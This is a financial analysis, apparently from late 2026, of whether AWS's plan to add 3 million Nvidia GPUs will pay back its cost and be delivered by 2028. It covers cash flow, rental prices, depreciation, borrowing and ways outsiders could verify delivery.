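In an invented example, a company's servers earn back a third of their price each year for five years, starting the year after it buys them. The company raises its purchases by 70% a year, about Amazon's rate for 2026, and then holds them steady.

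| Year | Purchases | Earned from earlier purchases | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| 2 | $170 | $33 | −$137 |
| 3 | $289 | $90 | −$199 |
| 4 | $289 | $186 | −$103 |
| 5 | $289 | $283 | −$6 |
| 6 | $289 | $379 | +$90 |

Every $100 of servers eventually brings in $167, yet free cash flow is negative for five years. It doesn't turn positive until three years after purchases stop growing. Including buildings would make free cash flow even more negative during those years, since the company pays for them earlier than for servers.

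Amazon seems to be in the first half of this table. It reported free cash flow of $38.2 billion in 2024, which fell to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Amazon.com Inc Earnings Call*. Free cash flow was still positive in the year to March 2026, at $1.2 billion, but by June it had become an outflow of $7.6 billion. In the year to September, the outflow reached $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier.

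Operating cash flow grew over that last period, from $130.7 billion to $168.3 billion, according to Amazon. Amazon's businesses therefore produced $37.6 billion more cash than the year before, while its net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion:

$14.8 billion + $37.6 billion − $94.8 billion = −$42.4 billion

AWS's operating income rose 56% in the third quarter, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, and its margin rose from about 35% to 39%. This is good evidence that the equipment already in service earns money. It is weaker evidence about the 2026 spending, because Amazon starts to depreciate a server only when it goes into use, so the accounts don't yet include depreciation on much of this year's equipment.

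Net income is a worse guide. The second-quarter figure included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Amazon's investments in Anthropic, as Fortune reported.

Investors have reacted unevenly to Amazon's spending plans. In February, its shares fell 11% in after-hours trading when it forecast $200 billion of capex, well above the roughly $146 billion analysts had expected, according to The Biggish. Investors reacted much better in July, when Amazon raised the forecast to $220 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Booming AWS Revenue Shields Amazon From Meta-Sized Backlash*. In October, the shares fell about 7% after hours, and D'Innocenzio cited worries about how fast Amazon was burning cash. But AI spending probably explains only part of that fall. Amazon left its 2026 capex forecast unchanged that day and missed analysts' earnings estimates, and Herrera reported weak advertising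 growth and a disappointing profit forecast for the holidays.

### Jassy's three-year break-even

On the a16z podcast of 23 October 2026, Jassy said that most server agreements run for five years and usually break even in three, according to 叶's Chinese translation. On the July earnings call, he said that for servers and networking equipment "it takes a little less than 3 years to break even", on average, as quoted by techstock01 in *Amazon 2Q26*. He also said that customers were signing contracts of at least five years for most new AI capacity, and that servers last at least five or six years.

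If these figures are right, the servers are a very good investment. Spending $100 and getting back $33 a year for five years is a return of about 20% a year, far above what Amazon pays to borrow.

Jassy's average covers Trainium and ordinary servers as well as Nvidia GPUs, so the GPUs alone could take longer to break even. He treats buildings as a separate investment, and he didn't say whether his break-even counts interest. His average is also a projection for the GPUs in this plan. Blackwell Ultra has been on AWS for about a year and Rubin for less than a week, so neither has had time to break even.

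Some independent evidence supports the five-year contracts. According to the investor Tunguz, Amazon's filing for the first quarter of 2026 put the average remaining life of its long-term customer contracts at 5.5 years, weighted by value. That average covers all AWS contracts, not just those for AI.

In October, Jassy told analysts that AWS was still shortening the time it takes to recover its capex. He said AI margins were improving much faster than margins in AWS's core business had at a similar stage, as 鲍 reported. Amazon doesn't publish its AI margin, so outsiders have to estimate it from rental prices.

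### What a GPU rents for

Rental prices for the same chip differ by a factor of three. In the table, B300 is Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU, GB300 is its rack-scale version, and B200 is the model before the B300. The November prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the September prices from GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, and the October prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

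| GPU | Price per hour | Kind of price | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price | 28 November |
| B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price | 28 November |
| GB300 | $4.31 | Lowest listing | September |
| B300 | $3.51 | Lowest listing | September |
| H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised | October |
| H100 | $2.74 | Index of transactions | October |

Neither the lowest listed price nor the implied prices are a good guide to what AWS earns. The lowest listing can be an outlier, such as GPUTable's 16 cents an hour for an H100. The implied prices are high and change quickly. Tunguz reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in the spring on another index.

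The indices also differ. A rise from $4.95 in April to $9.52 in November would be 92%, but the data company Silicon Data found that B200 spot rents rose by only 28% between May and November. Price increases between the April and May readings could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Rents rose less on longer contracts, according to Silicon Data's figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Over the same six months, they rose by 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts, compared with 28% for spot. Rents on five-year contracts would presumably change even less. Nobody publishes a price for a five-year contract, so the example below assumes $4.00 an hour for a Blackwell Ultra, which is between the two September listings.

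### The payback on one GPU

The hardware and building costs are the central estimates used above for the whole plan. Utilisation here means the share of hours a customer pays for, not the share of planned power a GPU draws.

| Input | Estimate or assumption |
|---|---|
| GPU with its share of the rack | $60,000 |
| Share of the building | 1.875 kW at $12 million per megawatt: $22,500 |
| Rent | $4.00 an hour |
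| Utilisation | 90% |
| Electricity | 1.875 kW × 1.15 PUE × 8,760 hours × 8 cents: $1,500 a year |
| Upkeep | 5% of the hardware price: $3,000 a year |

Rent: $4.00 × 8,760 hours × 90% = about $31,500 a year

After electricity and upkeep: $31,500 − $1,500 − $3,000 = $27,000 a year

Payback: ($60,000 + $22,500) ÷ $27,000 = 3.1 years

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time. Its last column shows what remains after AWS recovers the full $82,500, before interest and tax.

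| Case | Cash per year | Years to repay the GPU | Years to repay the GPU and building | Left at end of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, five-year life | $27,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 | $52,500 |
| Utilisation of 70% | $20,000 | 3.0 | 4.1 | $17,500 |
| Rent lower by a third | $16,500 | 3.6 | 5.0 | $0 |
| Three-year life | $27,000 | 2.2 | 3.1 | −$1,500 |
| Three-year life, rent lower by a third | $16,500 | 3.6 | 5.0 | −$33,000 |

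If rent is a third lower for the whole five years, AWS recovers exactly what it spent but earns no return. If the GPU lasts three years at the original rent, AWS still makes $21,000 on the GPU itself but does not quite cover the cost of the building. The building can house another GPU afterwards, so this shortfall is less important. Only the last row shows a serious loss, because AWS would not recover even the price of the GPU.

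To earn 10% a year, AWS would need to charge about $3.30 an hour if rent from the first GPU had to cover its whole share of the building's cost. Spreading the building's cost over 30 years lowers that to about $2.90. At $2.31, the B200's hourly rent in early March, only nine months ago, the GPU and its share of the building would take six years to pay back, longer than the GPU's assumed life.

Jassy's claim is modest by comparison. Recovering the cost of a $60,000 GPU in three years takes a rental price of about $3.10 an hour, less than any of the Blackwell Ultra prices above. A $90,000 Rubin would need about $4.70, or 50% more. Customers should be willing to pay that if Garman's figure of two and a half times the inference performance holds up in practice, but Rubin has no rental history yet.

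By the same calculation, for every GPU to break even in three years, 1 million Blackwell Ultras would have to bring in about $24.5 billion a year and 2 million Rubins about $74 billion. The total of almost $100 billion is four times the run rate of AWS's AI business in July. If AWS grew by 40% in each of the next two years, as Jassy projects, its run rate would rise from $184 billion to $361 billion, and the GPUs would have to supply 56% of the increase. That is possible, though it would leave less than half of the increase to come from Trainium and everything else.

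### How long a GPU keeps its value

The useful life in the example is also an accounting choice. Amazon uses straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount against profit each year, so a $60,000 GPU with a five-year life costs $12,000 a year.

Amazon extended the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six at the start of 2024. A year later it went back to five for some servers and networking equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development in its annual report for 2024. It expected the second change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion.

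With $240 billion of hardware in service, depreciation would be $40 billion a year over six years, $48 billion over five and $80 billion over three. Shortening the schedule from five years to three would increase annual depreciation by $32 billion, equal to 45% of AWS's annualized third-quarter operating income.

Critics think the shorter lives are more accurate. *Depreciation* (2025) compares AI hardware with Bitcoin-mining machines, which miners depreciated over five years although their economic life was about 16 months. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) again contrasts an even accounting charge with earnings that come mostly early in the hardware's life. Suppose the rent in the example began at $4.00 and fell by 30% a year. After two years the GPU would still be worth $36,000 in Amazon's accounts, but it would bring in only about $20,000 over the rest of its life.

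The investor Michael Burry accused Nvidia's customers of inflating their profits with unrealistically long depreciation schedules. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, seemed to answer him when she said that A100 GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. In MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, the head of a GPU cloud company also says that some of its GPUs have outlasted their depreciation schedule. Both speakers have a financial interest in GPUs being seen as long-lived, and a GPU can be fully used while renting for very little.

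Rents for the H100, which is about four years old, are better evidence. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year contract rents rose 40% from their low in October 2025. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 this October, more than SemiAnalysis estimates it costs to own a Blackwell Ultra. So far, rents have not fallen as quickly as the critics predicted.

The likely reason is the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in April that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Expensive memory also helps, because it makes replacements more expensive. Both conditions could end before 2028, when AWS and its competitors will have installed millions of faster chips. The H100's record supports a five-year life while GPUs are scarce, but these chips have not yet been through a glut.

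A long contract protects AWS from some of this, because a customer who has agreed to a fixed rent for five years bears the loss when the market price falls. Aran Khanna, of the cloud-cost company Archera, says AI is forcing customers into multiyear GPU commitments (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Under such commitments, AWS has to worry less about the chips losing value and more about whether the customer can keep paying.

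### Borrowing to cover the gap

Cash from Amazon's operations covered about 80% of its purchases of property and equipment in the year to September 2026, and the rest had to come from savings or borrowing. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that the company had issued debt during the year and still had "a lot of options", according to Tunguz. By then its long-term debt had reached $128.9 billion, below the $150 billion that the newsletter writer nikhs had set as a warning level.

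Leases are another source, because a developer such as Stack then does the borrowing and AWS pays rent.

Amazon can afford the present gap. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, borrowing $42.4 billion costs $2.1 billion a year, about 2% of the company's annualized third-quarter operating income. But the gap will probably grow. Assuming operating cash flow rises another 29%, to $217 billion, and capex reaches $300 billion in 2027, Amazon would be $83 billion short that year.

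Alphabet is also borrowing to build data centres. Tunguz reported that its free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since it went public in 2004, while Microsoft's stayed positive at $19.6 billion. According to 叶, the interviewer on the a16z podcast told Jassy that financial markets had begun to doubt whether the world had enough money for the build-out, and mentioned recent nervousness about CoreWeave's debt and shares.

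Amazon is in a stronger position than a company like CoreWeave because it has a profitable retail business as well as AWS. It is still at risk because its customers and competitors depend on the same investors. If investors stopped lending, AI labs might cut their spending just as weaker cloud companies were renting out GPUs at any price they could get.

### Over-building against contracted demand

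In *Prime Time for AWS*, Ojha names two ways the investment could disappoint. Models could become more efficient faster than demand grows, or competition could push down the price of inference. In either case, AWS would have more GPUs than it could rent out at the prices it had expected.

Jassy replies that AWS sells capacity before it buys the servers and can stop buying if demand weakens. Stopping would give AWS only limited protection. If demand collapsed in early 2028, AWS could avoid buying perhaps a sixth of the planned GPUs, but it would still have the ones already installed.

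Contracts protect those better, even if a customer eventually breaks one. Suppose an AI lab pays $4.00 an hour for two years and then leaves, and AWS finds a new customer at a third less. Over five years the GPU would bring in:

2 × $27,000 + 3 × $16,500 = $103,500

That is still $21,000 more than the GPU and its share of the building cost. The new rent would have to be more than half below the old one, under about $1.80, before AWS failed to get its money back. (Interest would make the margin thinner, and so would any months when the GPU stood idle.)

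The loss of one ordinary customer is unlikely to cause a fall of that size. It is much more plausible if the customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, which together account for an estimated 20–40% of AWS's backlog. Both also rent from other clouds, so a lab in trouble would probably give up machines at several companies, which would then all be looking for new customers at the same time.

AWS would then need ordinary businesses to use the capacity. Jassy expects their existing software to become the largest market for inference, but he admitted in July that he didn't know whether their demand would rise as steeply as demand from the labs has.

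The GPUs that AWS installs in 2026 and 2027 will therefore probably pay for themselves, since customers have reserved most of them and rents are well above the break-even level. The million due in 2028 are a riskier investment. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* quotes Jassy as saying in the podcast only that "a good chunk of '28 is sold out". The 2028 GPUs will mostly be the more expensive Rubins, and even on his three-year estimate, the last of them won't break even until late 2031.

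## Checking whether the GPUs are delivered by the end of 2028

AWS will have carried out the plan if 3 million additional Nvidia GPUs are running in its data centres by 31 December 2028. Neither AWS nor Nvidia publishes that number, so outsiders have to infer it from sales, spending and construction. The early signs are good, because Nvidia has started shipping Rubin in volume and the plan would account for an estimated one-eighth of its data-centre sales over the three years.

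### What counts as delivered

A GPU passes through four stages, and a count at each stage gives a different answer. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Count | What has happened | Example at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | The GPU has left the factory | 3.0 million |
| Installed | It is in a rack at an AWS data centre | 2.8 million |
| Powered | The rack has electricity, cooling and a network, and has passed its tests | 2.6 million |
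| Rented out | A customer is paying for it | 2.4 million |

The announcements best support counting only powered GPUs. AWS said in March that it would "add" GPUs across its cloud regions, and Amazon said in August that it would "deploy" them. A GPU in a warehouse, or in a rack without electricity, adds nothing to a cloud region. By this count, AWS in the example would have missed its target by 400,000 GPUs even though Nvidia had shipped them all.

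AWS hasn't promised to rent out all the GPUs, and it may keep some for its own services or as spares. Another weakness of counting rented GPUs is that Nvidia itself may be renting some of them. Nvidia rents computing from cloud companies, and its agreements with them, together with its data-centre leases, came to $102 billion in October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

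Both parts of the plan are additions, so retiring old H100s doesn't count against AWS. Replacing a broken GPU shouldn't count in its favour.

### An accelerator every 14 seconds

The only public installation rate comes from Jassy, who told analysts in October 2026 that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. There are 31.5 million seconds in a year:

31.5 million ÷ 14 = about 2.25 million accelerators a year

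To install 3 million GPUs in three years, AWS needs to install one every 32 seconds. Jassy's rate is more than twice as fast, but it isn't for Nvidia GPUs alone.

Millward paraphrased Jassy's sentence about the rate, using the words "an AI accelerator", and quoted only the next sentence, "Almost as fast as we install capacity, customers are gobbling it up." D'Innocenzio wrote "an AI chip". The Chinese transcript that 鲍 published, an AI-assisted translation, also has "AI accelerator". None of the three versions of the sentence about the rate mentions Nvidia or Trainium.

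Trainium is an AI accelerator, so the rate almost certainly includes it. A year earlier, CRN reported that Jassy described AWS's capacity as including chips, mainly Trainium and Nvidia's. Trainium's share is probably large and growing, since revenue commitments for it had risen more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍's transcript.

(The transcript counts accelerators with a Chinese word normally used for whole machines. If each were a server with eight GPUs, AWS would be installing 18 million GPUs a year. At $60,000 each they would cost more than $1 trillion, so Jassy must have meant single chips.)

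The next table compares the October rate with what the plan needs each year, using Amazon's dates and an even split of the March GPUs.

| Year | Nvidia GPUs needed | One every | Share of the October rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 million | 63 seconds | 22% |
| 2027 | 1.5 million | 21 seconds | 67% |
| 2028 | 1.0 million | 32 seconds | 44% |

AWS could be on schedule for 2026 even if more than three-quarters of the accelerators were Trainium. Staying on schedule in 2027 is much harder. If half the accelerators in October were Trainium and AWS kept installing Trainiums at that pace, it would need to install 1.1 million Trainiums and 1.5 million GPUs in 2027, or one accelerator every 12 seconds. Jassy also didn't say what period his rate covers, and AWS may not sustain a good month's rate for a year.

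### What outsiders can watch

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Whether Nvidia's total sales are growing as planned | How many GPUs go to AWS |
| Nvidia's customer disclosures | Whether one buyer provides 10% or more of revenue | Usually, who the buyer is |
| Amazon's capex | Whether Amazon is spending enough | What it bought |
| AWS's power additions | Whether there is enough electricity for the GPUs | Which machines use it |
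| New AWS instance types | That a generation of GPU has reached AWS | How many GPUs AWS has |
| Utility filings | A site's planned load and start date | What the site will contain |
| Satellite-based estimates | Whether the buildings and cooling equipment exist | What is in the racks |

Most of these sources can reveal a failure but can't confirm that the GPUs were delivered. For example, the plan should cost Amazon about $139 billion in 2027, on the central estimate. If Amazon's total capex that year were only $200 billion, and three-quarters went to AWS, just $11 billion would remain for Trainium and everything else at AWS. Spending that low would mean the GPUs were late or far cheaper than estimated. Capex of $300 billion would be enough for the plan, but AWS could have spent the money on Trainium instead.

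AWS's new power capacity provides a similar check. The GPUs due in 2027 need an estimated 4.7 GW, so if AWS adds less than that, many of them can't be running unless AWS has switched off older machines.

Nvidia's customer disclosures are of limited use for checking deliveries to AWS. Nvidia usually refers to its largest customers by letter, and many of them are manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies. AWS could therefore be one of the biggest users of Nvidia's GPUs without appearing among these customers. The latest quarterly filing is also late, though Kress said on 1 December that it was nearly complete.

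The launch of a new instance type is good evidence of when AWS began deploying a GPU model. When Garman launched P7-Rubin in December, AWS must have had some working Rubins, but a few racks would have been enough. The number of regions that offer the instance is a better guide to how far the deployment has progressed. Whether a customer can get one is a poor guide, because an instance can sell out either because AWS has few of the GPUs or because many customers want them.

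Utility filings often state how much power a customer has requested and the years in which that amount will increase. Companies sometimes ask regulators to keep these details confidential, and a site may use less power than the customer requested.

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements, and estimates a site's power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. This can reveal a half-finished building that a company has described as on schedule. But a satellite image would look much the same whether a site with 500 megawatts of IT power held about 159,000 Rubins or none. Smaller sites and leased halls are also easy to miss, and AWS plans to spread the GPUs over many regions.

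The best evidence would be a statement from AWS of how many Nvidia GPUs it has put into service since the start of 2026. A good time to ask would be early 2028, when about 2 million should be running.

### Nvidia's supply

Customer demand was high enough to double Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028, but in August Kress forecast growth of about 70%, an outlook she called "supply-constrained", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). The market had expected about 45%, according to 권's Korean report *아마존, 엔비디아 GPU 200만개 추가* (2026).

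The forecast has since risen to about 75%, from a higher starting point. Kress repeated it on 1 December and said demand still exceeded supply. If customers still want twice as much as the year before, Nvidia can meet seven-eighths of their demand:

1.75 ÷ 2 = 87.5%

On Nvidia's schedule, AWS should receive 1 million of the August GPUs during fiscal 2028. If Nvidia cut every customer's deliveries equally, AWS would get 125,000 fewer. The shortfall will probably be smaller, because Kress described the AWS plan and the shortage on the same call and presumably considered the two together.

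The two main causes of the shortage are limited capacity for advanced packaging and a limited supply of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins a GPU's dies and memory on a shared base, and few companies have the specialised factories it requires. Nvidia can't ship a Rubin without all eight of its memory stacks, so 2 million Rubins need 16 million stacks.

Nvidia is trying to prevent a shortage by committing to buy parts and factory capacity in advance. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. They make a shortage less likely but don't guarantee that suppliers will deliver on time.

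Revenue can also grow because prices rise. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If the average price of a GPU rose by 50%, 75% more revenue would mean only 17% more GPUs.

### The first Rubin shipments

In November, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks had shipped, and Kress said in the same release that the company's roadmap was "on track". Shilov put first-quarter sales of the racks at $20 billion, which is 19% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Kress had predicted almost exactly that share in August.

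At the earlier estimate of $90,000–110,000 per GPU, $20 billion would buy about 180,000–220,000 Rubins across all of Nvidia's customers. Under the August plan, AWS alone is due to receive an average of 250,000 GPUs a quarter. Nvidia therefore has to make far more Rubins, unless AWS takes many Blackwell Ultras instead.

A slow start isn't yet a reason for concern. If AWS received one-eighth of the first 220,000 Rubins and no other GPUs under the August plan, it would have about 28,000. It would then need 282,000 a quarter over the remaining seven quarters, 13% more than the original average.

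Nvidia's management has also become more stable. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him as chief executive ten days later. The company's independent investigation continues, but Kress said Nvidia's plans were "completely still intact".

### The plan's share of Nvidia's output

Nvidia doesn't publish how many GPUs it makes, so the estimate uses its revenue. Nvidia's fiscal years 2027 to 2029 almost match calendar years 2026 to 2028, which makes the comparison easier.

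For fiscal 2027, the table uses revenue of $96.2 billion for the second quarter, $115.8 billion for the third and Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the fourth. The first quarter is set at $82 billion, halfway between the second quarter and the $68.1 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. The total is $424 billion. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 to $742 billion. The 25% growth used for the table's last year is a guess. Data centres provided 93% of revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, and the table applies that share to every year.

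| Calendar year | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | AWS's spending on the GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $394 billion | $30 billion | 8% |
| 2027 | $690 billion | $120 billion | 17% |
| 2028 | $863 billion | $90 billion | 10% |
| Total | $1,947 billion | $240 billion | 12% |

The spending figures use the central estimate for GPUs in their racks. The plan's share of the total would be 9% with the low estimate of $180 billion and 16% with the high estimate of $305 billion. With the central estimate, the share would be 14% if Nvidia's sales didn't grow at all in the last year, or 10% if the plan adds only 2.25 million GPUs.

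These shares are all plausible for one of Nvidia's largest customers. AWS accounts for roughly a fifth of the more than $700 billion that the four biggest spenders expect to invest in 2026, although much of its money goes to Trainium. Nvidia should be able to supply the GPUs, but 2027 is the difficult year because AWS would need about a sixth of Nvidia's data-centre sales while other customers were also asking for more than Nvidia could make.

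### How delivery could slip

A delay to Rubin would be the most serious product problem, because most of the 2 million GPUs will probably be Rubins. A delay to Rubin Ultra would matter less. 권 lists Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra as the GPUs in the August plan, with no minimum for any of them, so AWS could take more of the older chips and still reach its total.

The delay would then not show up in the GPU count. If AWS installed 500,000 Blackwell Ultras instead of Rubins, it would still have 3 million GPUs, but their total computing power at FP8 would be about 3 million H100 equivalents, or 16%, lower than planned.

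Late grid connections would reduce the number of GPUs with power but not Nvidia's sales. If a site with 500 megawatts of total power were not connected by the end of 2028, about 138,000 Rubin GPUs would be without power (at a PUE of 1.15 and 3.15 kW per GPU). Nvidia would already have booked the revenue, and Amazon's capex would include most of the cost. An outsider who looked only at the financial results would conclude that the plan was complete.

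When power is short, AWS may give some of it to ordinary servers before GPUs. AGI 2050 reports that Jassy said on the a16z podcast that AI labs will pay very high premiums for power and chips, but that AWS won't displace its long-standing customers to serve them.

Weaker demand is mainly a risk for the 2028 GPUs, even though Jassy told analysts in July that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking", as CRN reported.

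Demand could also shift from Nvidia to Trainium. If AWS filled its 2028 buildings with Trainium4, it could fall well short of 3 million Nvidia GPUs even as its revenue, its power use and Jassy's count of accelerators kept rising.
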